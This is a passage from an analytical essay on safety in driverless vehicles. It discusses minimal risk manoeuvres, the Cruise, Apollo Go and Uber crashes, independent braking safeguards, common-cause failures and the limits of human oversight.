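Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) report in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They varied the braking rate and the reaction time of the vehicle behind, and concluded that such a stop could be unsafe under their assumptions.

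Crash reports show that the vehicle behind is a concern. In data for 2021 to 2025, NHTSA found that the most common crashes with automated driving engaged were rear-end, angle and sideswipe collisions while the car was slowing or stopped. The data include ordinary stops at traffic lights, so they do not measure how dangerous minimal risk manoeuvres are.

The second half of the formula requires the stopped car to remain safe at every later moment, which is also hard to achieve on a real road. The car can keep its brakes on indefinitely, but other vehicles may still hit it. Kröger and Brettin found that a stop on the shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes, and they advise ending it as soon as possible.

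### Safe states and minimal risk conditions

SAE International defines a "minimal risk condition" as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway at night can meet it.

Some researchers therefore reserve the term "safe state" for a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Brettin and colleagues take this distinction from Stolte and others, who point out that a minimal risk condition may exceed the risk that people accept. "Minimal" means only that the car has taken the least dangerous option left, which may still be bad. Brettin and colleagues add that a car that stops without taking account of its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end up somewhere safe.

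A company cannot show that its car is safe just by showing that it reaches a minimal risk condition after every fault on its engineers' list. The engineers must also know where the car will stop, how long it will stay there and what the traffic around it will be doing.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise's filing includes two investigations that the company commissioned after the most serious accident in its history. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, studied what the car did, and Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, studied what the company told regulators.

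At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at 21.7 miles per hour without braking, which threw her into the taxi's lane, and then fled.

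The taxi's software began to brake a quarter of a second before impact. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her with its left front wheel. Exponent thought that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses figures from the same investigation to argue that the taxi could have missed her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane.

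The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. It moved off again one-twentieth of a second later.

Cruise had programmed its taxis to respond to a collision according to where the impact was and how serious it seemed. This collision called for an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the taxi's lidars had stopped detecting most of the woman's body and could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, for which the response was to pull over in the outermost lane.

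The taxi was already in that lane, so even this response should have left it where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software calculated that the taxi had not reached an acceptable place to stop. The taxi set off to find one, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

A check on the wheel-speed sensors, unrelated to the collision software, then stopped the taxi. The woman's body was resisting the taxi's movement, so one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The check detected the mismatch and put the taxi into a degraded state, which required it to stop. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

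That check did what supporters of independent hardware hope for. It measured something an obstruction would disturb, so it helped even though the rest of the system had misread the situation. But it took effect four seconds after the taxi had moved off, and the taxi needed another three seconds to stop, so the check limited the harm but did not prevent it.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman treats the crash as functional insufficiency. The manoeuvre would have been reasonable after a light knock on the side, but no movement was safe with a person trapped underneath.

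Exponent also noted that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have continued without investigating. Koopman argues the taxi should at least have waited for permission from Cruise's remote staff, who connected only after it had started pulling over.

Cruise made its taxis pull over to get them out of active traffic. The company's relations with the city were already poor because its taxis had obstructed roads and emergency crews. A taxi that never moved after a collision would have spared this woman further injury, but it would also have blocked a lane after every minor scrape.

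The accident led to several penalties, but much of the damage to Cruise came from how it handled the aftermath. Its staff met regulators the next day and tried to show them the full video, but connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. Nobody pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 Cruise employees had been told of it by then. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone.

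On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose a manoeuvre that had increased the risk of further injury. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, they might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay still. Hawkins, in *Cruise hit with $1.5 million fine for failing to report robotaxi crash*, says the fine followed two reports to NHTSA that left out the dragging. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024).

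FintecDaily reports that a driverless taxi run by the Chinese company Hello did not stop immediately after a crash in Zhuzhou in November 2025. The following month, a pedestrian ended up under one of Hello's cars, and the company suspended the service.

### The Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan

The car in San Francisco should not have moved after it stopped, whereas the problem in Wuhan was that so many cars stopped and stayed in place.

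Calls to the traffic police began at about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Zhang, a reporter for the Chinese news service ECNS. Apollo Go taxis were standing on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing, and other drivers had to steer round them. Reuters cites a traffic officer as saying that at least 100 cars were affected, while the 凤凰网 commentary puts the number at 80 to 100.

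The police mentioned only a "system failure", while the commentary blamed a lost connection to Baidu's servers. A passenger's account, quoted by FintecDaily, gives the commentary some support. His car hesitated, turned a corner and stopped. A customer service agent told him there was a network fault, but the agent may not have known the real cause.

The police reported no injuries. According to the commentary, several following vehicles ran into stopped taxis. Both accounts can be true if the crashes were minor. None of these reports states how many crashes there were or how severe they were, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous the stoppage was. Similar cars were stopped on an elevated highway, where a faster or less attentive driver could have caused a much worse crash.

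Reports also differ about the passengers. The police said that everyone got out safely, while local media reported that some people were trapped for nearly two hours. The traffic officer's explanation partly reconciles these accounts. The doors would open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, so they called the police. For FintecDaily's passenger, the screen showed a message to stay seated and expect help within five minutes. After ten, he pressed the emergency button, reached an agent and walked away. According to the commentary, others on an elevated road got no effective help from the button or the car's phone and had to wait for traffic officers.

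A door that opens is therefore not enough to make a stopped car safe for the people inside. A passenger at an ordinary kerb can get out and walk home, but a passenger stopped in the middle of an elevated road must either stay in a car that another vehicle may hit or cross moving traffic on foot.

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. After service partly resumed in August, people in Caidian, one of the outlying areas it now served, waited a long time without getting a car. Baidu's new terms of service, dated 18 August, list network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

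Stalled taxis were already a known hazard. Several Apollo Go cars had stopped in Wuhan's streets and caused traffic jams in July 2024, and a power cut in San Francisco had stranded Waymo's taxis in December 2025. The scale of the later Wuhan stoppage was new. The usual definition of a minimal risk condition applies to one car at a time, and each taxi may have met it. A driver can easily pass one stopped car, but dozens on the same ring roads can hold up a city's traffic, including ambulances.

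### Rules on stopping and moving off again

Regulators have specified how a car should stop in more detail than what should happen next. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways but still have a driver available. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. In the earlier example, this was the gentler rate, and the driver behind could stop in time. The car may not move off again without manual input.

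A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to give that input, so other rules have to determine who may release it. Kröger and Brettin compare several. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles let a car leave its minimal risk condition only after the car's own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to take part. Under German and Swiss rules, a remote operator checks the manoeuvre the car proposes. If a car in Switzerland cannot move itself, a driver has to come to it.

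It is unclear whether any of these rules would have kept the Cruise taxi in place. Its first halt lasted a twentieth of a second, and its software treated that halt as a step toward the final stop. A rule about leaving a minimal risk condition helps only if the first halt after a collision counts as one. Kröger and Brettin also found no detailed requirements for moving a car with a fault nobody can clear, which they consider a gap in the regulations.

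China has drafted a rule that bears directly on the Wuhan stoppage. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems for consultation in February 2026, before the stoppage. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, the version completed on 16 June requires a car to use its on-board systems to cope when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and does not allow it to leave the problem to remote staff. In July this was still an approval draft, awaiting a final decision and not yet binding.

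The effect of such a rule would depend on what regulators accept as coping. According to the commentary, the taxis in Wuhan responded locally to the lost connection by stopping where they were. If regulators accept that response, the rule would not prevent another stoppage. A car required to leave the traffic lane before stopping would need enough working equipment and software on board to do so without help.

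### Making the stop safer

Engineers can reply that San Francisco and Wuhan are arguments for better stops, not against stopping. They have several ways to improve them.

A company can confine its cars to places where they can make an acceptable stop. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should stay off a road if its emergency manoeuvre there would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can otherwise drive there well. This rule might exclude an elevated highway without a shoulder. Like other operating limits, it would also protect against failures with unforeseen causes. But a taxi service that followed it strictly would lose some of its most useful routes.

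Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to remote help. Suppose a car reaches roadworks outside its operating limits, and a person elsewhere guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, that person can no longer stop the car, and the driving system is somewhere its makers didn't design it to work. The researchers propose letting the car enter only if a dedicated on-board system can still bring it to an adequate stop there without the connection.

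Fail-operational parts give the car more places to stop. In the example of the simple controller, a car braking from 20 metres per second stopped within 50 metres. If duplicate steering, brakes and power let it drive for another minute at that speed, it can cover 1,200 metres, which may be enough to reach an exit or a side street. Zheng and colleagues point out that the extra parts add cost and weight, and that the logic for switching between them can also fail.

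A fleet operator also needs to avoid sending all its cars to the same place. Kröger and Brettin, who studied private cars, note that a shoulder may not have room for several vehicles. A central computer cannot assign spaces to taxis that have lost their connection, so the operator could give each car a different stopping place in advance and let cars continue on their own software for different lengths of time. If the connection came back within a few minutes, many would never have to stop. But until it came back, the operator could not withdraw a car that had begun to drive dangerously.

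After a collision, an interlock could hold the brakes on until a person confirmed that nobody was under the car. It would work even if the software got the location of the impact wrong, as long as a sensor registered the contact. In San Francisco, the software detected a collision but got its location wrong, so such an interlock would have kept the taxi still. However, cars would block lanes more often after harmless contacts, and a car held in a dangerous place could be hit again before anyone checked it.

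Most of these improvements, except the interlock, require more of the car than a plain stop does. Braking in lane needs little more than brakes and some steering, so engineers can build a separate device for it and test it thoroughly. Pulling over also needs a view of the road, a correct map and a judgement about what has just happened. If the car uses its main driving software for that, the manoeuvre may fail for the same reason the car needed to stop. A second, independent set of sensors and software would avoid some of those shared failures, but it would be far more complicated than the spring-loaded brake on a lift.

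## Whether a safeguard can detect what the driving software misses

A checker can stop a car only after detecting a danger, and it adds protection only if it detects dangers that the driving software misses. It must also avoid braking when nothing is wrong, because an unneeded emergency stop can cause a crash. Supporters of independent hardware think a separate sensor with simple rules can do both. Sceptics expect such a device either to miss the same things as the main software or to brake for harmless things such as shadows.

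### The pedestrian crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any marked crossing. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A backup operator sat at the wheel but was looking down.

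The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 miles per hour. The following table, based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software interpreted her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
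| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and its previous positions. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the woman as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and vehicles or bicycles in a traffic lane as following that lane. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or move parallel to the car, while she was walking steadily towards its path. Recognising her as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because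 the software could predict that someone would cross away from a marked crossing only if it had tracked them continuously as a pedestrian.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer round her. With 1.2 seconds left, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that it could check whether the danger was real and the operator could take over. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the wait, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. It had lost some speed, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

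Uber's limits on the software's braking were a problem as well as the one-second wait. When the software recognised the emergency, the car had about 22 metres left. Police estimated that it could brake at 9 metres per second squared (0.92 g), which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked at full strength immediately. But Uber limited the software to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching that level took 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, even without the wait, a car braking within these limits would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour.

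The driving system reported no fault during the trip, so duplicate sensors and computers would not have helped. Uber knew that people crossed in the middle of the block, since it trained its operators for this and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Anyone would have listed hitting a pedestrian as a possible harm, but the software's constant reclassification of the pedestrian was an unexpected way for it to happen.

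### What Volvo's emergency braking would have done

Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which used a separate radar and camera. This braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

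After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car missed her because it slowed enough to give her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

The Tempe crash is the strongest evidence from the road that an independent safeguard can catch an error nobody anticipated. Volvo's engineers did not need to know that Uber's software discarded position histories, just as the designers of the Therac-20's circuits did not need to know about its programming error. Uber also ran a simulation in which a revised version of its software braked more than four seconds before the impact, but its engineers made that revision after they had learned from the crash what to fix.

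This evidence is limited because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at almost 44 miles per hour, just above the system's stated limit of 43 for pedestrians. But independent tests give Volvo's findings some support. The British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. The European New Car Assessment Programme found that a similar Volvo could avoid an adult crossing its path at up to 37 miles per hour. The system's braking would probably have made the impact much less severe, but it is less certain that the car would have avoided the woman.

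Volvo's system was also more complicated than a lift brake, because it had to detect a person from camera and radar data and predict that she was on a collision course. It would have helped because a different company had built it, and its weaknesses were different from those of the driving software.

Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on when each system should have priority. These changes allowed Volvo's automatic braking to stay on. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by previously switching that braking off without fully replacing it.

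### When two safeguards fail together

A second system adds less protection the more often it fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the driving software misses a serious danger in one hour of every 10,000, and that a separate checker fails equally often. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour once in every 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000).

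Now suppose that 5 per cent of each system's failures have a cause that disables both. A shared cause then occurs once in 10,000 ÷ 0.05 hours, or 200,000, and defeats both systems every time. If *p* is each system's chance of failing in an hour and *s* is the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is:

sp + ((1 − s)p)²

The second term covers unrelated failures that happen to coincide. It is so small that the shared failures soon determine the result.

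| Share of failures in common | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 5% | 200,000 hours |
| 20% | 50,000 hours |

A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers 40,000 hours a day. If the two systems' failures had no shared causes, the fleet would have a joint failure about once every seven years. If 5 per cent of failures had shared causes, it would have one every five days. A third system would not help if the same causes disabled it too.

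Engineers therefore gain more from finding shared causes of failure than from improving each system separately. The car in Tempe had three types of sensor, but one program combined their data, chose the classification and discarded the history, so an error in that program undid the benefit of having different sensors. Interference between the two companies' radars could have been another shared cause, this time of failures in both the main system and its safeguard.

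### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether having different people write versions of the same program makes the versions' errors independent. Students at two American universities worked from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

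The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the task. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been tested extensively.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the least reliable was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, about ten times as often. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

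About half of the mistakes that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. More than one of the students who wrote the programs forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The specification was clear on both issues. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students who had never spoken to each other made mistakes in the same parts.

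Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result. They tested one application, using programs of no more than about 1,000 lines written by students, most of whom had little professional experience. The student with the most experience of this type of software still made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it.

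Testing can't easily show whether a particular pair of programs fails independently. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when the required reliability is extremely high. In the illustrative example, someone would have to observe the two systems for several hundred million hours to confirm that they fail together only once in every 100 million.

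According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. If one model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Shared weaknesses in sensors and perception

Different types of sensor are more likely to fail independently than software written by different programmers, because the sensors measure different things. Darkness can hide a pedestrian from a camera, but it doesn't affect radar or lidar, which send out their own signals. Ferreira and Fallahi describe the three types as overlapping but not equivalent, so losing one removes some information the others cannot replace.

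Weather can weaken several types of sensor at once, as fog does in Ferreira and Fallahi's model. They warn that adding up sensor scores as they do does not give a probability, and that engineers must model common causes of failure separately. For example, spray from a lorry can coat every sensor on the front of a car, and a minor collision can knock a camera and a lidar out of line if they share a bracket.

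The software that interprets the sensors is harder to separate. Suppose two companies train neural networks on similar street images that include few people pushing bicycles at night. Both networks may then misclassify such a person, even if their designs have nothing in common. They would make the same error for much the same reason that the students forgot the same angle.

A company can measure part of this overlap. When one system detects an obstacle and the other does not, the car can record the disagreement, and engineers can find out which was right. Obstacles that both systems miss matter most for the calculation, but they are the hardest to count because the car records no disagreement. Engineers learn of them only if there is a crash or a person reviews the recording.

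### False alarms

A more sensitive checker would detect more dangers, but it would also brake unnecessarily more often. Suppose a checker examines the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm only once in a million checks. A million checks take 100,000 seconds, so the car would make an unneeded emergency stop about once every 28 hours of driving. The example fleet of 4,000 cars would make more than 1,400 of these stops a day.

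Real emergencies are much rarer. If the main software misses a serious danger once in 10,000 hours, the checker will brake unnecessarily about 360 times for each time it is needed. Even if only one unneeded stop in 100 led to a rear-end crash, the checker would cause between three and four such crashes for each danger it averted. The safeguard would therefore do some harm, but it might still be worthwhile if the crashes were minor and the danger averted was hitting a pedestrian at 40 miles per hour.

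Engineers have several ways to reduce false alarms, and each has a drawback. The checker can wait for several alarms in a row before acting, which removes momentary errors but not a misleading shadow that lasts for a second. The car also keeps moving during the wait, covering 2 metres every tenth of a second at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour). The Therac-25's radiation shut-off waited for three high readings and acted too late. During Uber's one-second wait, the car travelled about 19 of its last 22 metres.

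The checker can also require two sensors to agree before it brakes, which nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more dangers. Suppose each sensor misses one danger in 100 and raises one false alarm per million checks, with independent errors and ten checks a second. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the checker misses one danger in 10,000, but the car stops unnecessarily about every 14 hours. If both must agree, the checker misses about one danger in 50.

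Another option is to brake later. A car doing 25 miles per hour that can brake at 8 metres per second squared can wait until 0.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. At 62 miles per hour, it has to start braking 1.7 seconds before. In that extra second, the car may change lanes or the obstacle may move away, so a checker for fast roads has to act on weaker evidence. Uber removed its one-second wait after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

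The need to avoid false alarms is also why driving software classifies objects at all. In Tempe, a program that ignored the woman's classification and extended her movement in a straight line might have predicted the collision in time. But it would also predict that every pedestrian approaching a kerb will walk into the road, and that every car approaching a junction will drive through it. To predict that most of them will stop, it would need some of the interpretation that the main software is supposed to provide.

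Drivers' reports show that false braking happens, but not how often. In 2023 NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner lorries, with 18 complaints of automatic braking when there was no obstacle. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that some of the lorries stopped completely in a traffic lane and that the investigation remains open. Other lorry drivers told regulators that the shadow of a bridge, or a guardrail on a bend, had set off their brakes. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a driver's lorry jackknife and nearly hit the central barrier.

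Land Line is published by a drivers' association that opposes compulsory emergency braking on lorries, and a rate cannot be calculated from complaints without mileage figures. A car is also less likely than an articulated lorry to lose control when it brakes hard, but its passengers and the driver behind still face some of the same danger, as in the phantom braking that Tesla owners reported.

### The American rule on emergency braking

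Regulators have to make the same compromise when they decide how well emergency braking must work. In May 2024, NHTSA issued a rule requiring it on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Twenty manufacturers had promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, and by the end of 2023 they were fitting it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles. The rule would set a minimum standard of performance.

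According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the rule requires a car to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The car must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian, even if it cannot avoid the collision. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

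The manufacturers' association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month. In Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the association calls the 62-mile-per-hour requirement unrealistic and predicts that the standard would make cars brake erratically. The companies would have to pay to meet the standard, but their objection is consistent with the arithmetic, since the system must trigger the brakes well over a second before impact to avoid hitting a stationary car at that speed.

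On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking rule. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Despite that headline, the extension is not yet final. NHTSA also wants to test whether the systems can detect their own malfunctions and warn the driver. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the agency is inviting evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking.

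NHTSA justifies the delay by citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Uber's car in Tempe was doing 44 miles per hour at night, so these results make Volvo's assumption of perfect sensors more doubtful. However, these systems are mass-produced for cars with human drivers. A driverless taxi can carry lidar and better radar for the same job, and its makers can choose a lower speed if the checker needs one.

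The rule also covers only hazards that somebody has listed. It tests whether a car stops for another vehicle or a pedestrian, but not whether it stops for a barrier across a closed road or a fallen power line.

### Which dangers a separate sensor can detect

A separate sensor is most likely to catch what the driving software misses when a solid object is directly ahead. Radar and lidar can measure the distance to the object and how fast that distance is shrinking, and a simple program can use those measurements to calculate when to brake. The program does not need to identify the object as a bus, a fallen tree or a woman with a bicycle, so a checker that read the lidar directly could have helped when Cruise's software misjudged the articulated bus.

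Even solidity is sometimes hard to judge. Lidar can detect a cloud of steam, which a car can drive through, and radar can pick up a metal plate lying flat on the road. A checker that brakes for steam is a nuisance on an empty street and dangerous in fast traffic. Engineers can reduce these errors by comparing readings from different sensors. They can also test steam and metal plates repeatedly on a track, because the physical effects are limited in number and do not depend on local customs.

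A checker can stop the car from hitting a cone, but it may not keep the car out of a closed lane, because road crews often leave gaps between cones that are wide enough for a car. When Waymo's taxis entered closed sections of freeway, a distance sensor would have registered any open path ahead as clear. To detect the closure, a system has to interpret a row of cones as a sign that the whole lane is closed.

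A police officer's signal needs still more interpretation. A raised hand may mean stop or may be a greeting to somebody across the street. The system has to recognise the uniform, work out which driver the officer is facing and know that the signal overrides a green light. The officer may also be standing to one side, where no emergency brake would react. The same applies to a school bus's flashing lights and to fire hoses across a street.

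Engineers could build a second system that recognises cones and gestures, but it would probably need neural networks and large collections of labelled street scenes, like the main software. It might catch some of the main system's errors, but it would probably have some of the same gaps. Its makers also couldn't prove how it would behave, which they can do for a small braking program.

Alternatively, equipment on the road could send the information in a form that a simple device can read. A crew closing a lane could set up a radio transmitter, and a receiver in each car could stop it from entering the lane, however the driving software interpreted the cones. The electrical contact on a lift door works in much the same way, preventing the lift from moving while the door is open. The transmitter would protect a site only if the crew remembered to switch it on, and an officer who had just arrived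 at a crash would probably not have one.

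## Whether human overseers catch the remaining failures

Human overseers could catch even unforeseen hazards without a list of what to look for, because people have the judgement that Cummings finds lacking in neural networks. A driver who comes upon a row of cones, or an officer with a raised hand, can understand the scene without a radio transmitter. In the Cruise accident in San Francisco, anyone who had seen the impact would have kept the taxi still.

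But an overseer has to see the danger in time and have some way to act on it. The people who oversee driverless cars differ greatly in both respects.

| Person | What they see | What they can do | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver at the wheel | The road and the car's movement | Steer and brake | Within seconds, if alert |
| Remote assistant | Images from the car, usually after it requests help | Answer a question or suggest a path | Within seconds, or much later if there is a queue |
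| Passenger | The view from the cabin | Press a stop button, call for help or get out | Seconds to stop the car, minutes to get help |
| Police officer or firefighter | The whole scene outside | Direct traffic, phone the company or move the car | Minutes, once they arrive |

### Test drivers who take control

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report each time a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The industry calls this a disengagement. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

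A driver who grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a ditch has caught a failure, whether or not the car's makers foresaw it. Reports of drivers taking over are therefore evidence that people catch some of the software's mistakes. They are weaker evidence that people prevent crashes, because a careful driver takes over early and never learns whether the software would have avoided a crash on its own.

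*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained driver at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and Waymo estimated from simulations that the drivers prevented another 29 by taking over. That estimate comes from the company itself and depends on its assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

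The California DMV warns that disengagement reports are not meant for comparing companies. One company may tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt and another may tell them to wait, so a high count may reflect cautious drivers rather than bad software. The reports also leave out tests in simulation, on private roads and in other states.

The most serious gap is that companies do not have to report disengagements for cars that operate under a deployment permit, as Waymo's driverless taxis do. When a company removes the safety driver, it loses the person who catches the errors and much of the record of those errors.

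The DMV has proposed replacing these reports with others that depend less on a driver's judgement. Companies would report traffic violations, system failures and cars that become immobilised. During testing, they would also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking would count as hard if the car decelerated at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and lost at least 3 metres per second of speed. These events are easier to count consistently than disengagements, but a record of hard braking does not show whether the car avoided a pedestrian or braked for a shadow.

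### Why watching is difficult

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main problem with human oversight in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poorly suited to both jobs.

Even a motivated person cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. People who rarely operate a machine by hand also lose the skill, but they must take over when the machine is in trouble. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may require the most investment in operator training.

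The problem gets worse as driving software improves. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier examples. A safety driver who works 2,000 hours a year will encounter one about every five years and has to be paying attention when it happens. If engineers halve the error rate, the average wait grows to ten years.

In 2013, Google, whose car project became Waymo, let employees travel on freeways in cars that drove themselves but still needed supervision. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had seen some employees napping, putting on make-up or using their phones. Google gave up on that product and concentrated on cars that needed no driver.

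Drivers who have stopped paying attention also need time to understand what is happening. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and prompted them to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, enough for a real car to travel 60 to 800 metres. People would probably hurry more in an emergency, so the longest times exaggerate the danger. But these drivers were prompted, whereas when software fails without detecting its own failure, drivers have to notice the problem themselves.

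Companies can shorten shifts, put a second person in the car or fit a camera that detects when the driver looks away. All of these help, but they still rely on people to monitor the car, and Bainbridge gave good reasons to think people do that badly.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, that person takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for instance, prosecutors charged the operator, who had been looking down, but not the company. Operators can still be at fault, but a company that expects them to take the blame has less reason to check whether anyone could do the job.

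### Remote assistants

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people to help the cars remotely. Brettin and colleagues quote SAE International's distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. Remote assistance means giving the car information or advice so that it can continue its trip when its driving system meets a situation it cannot manage.

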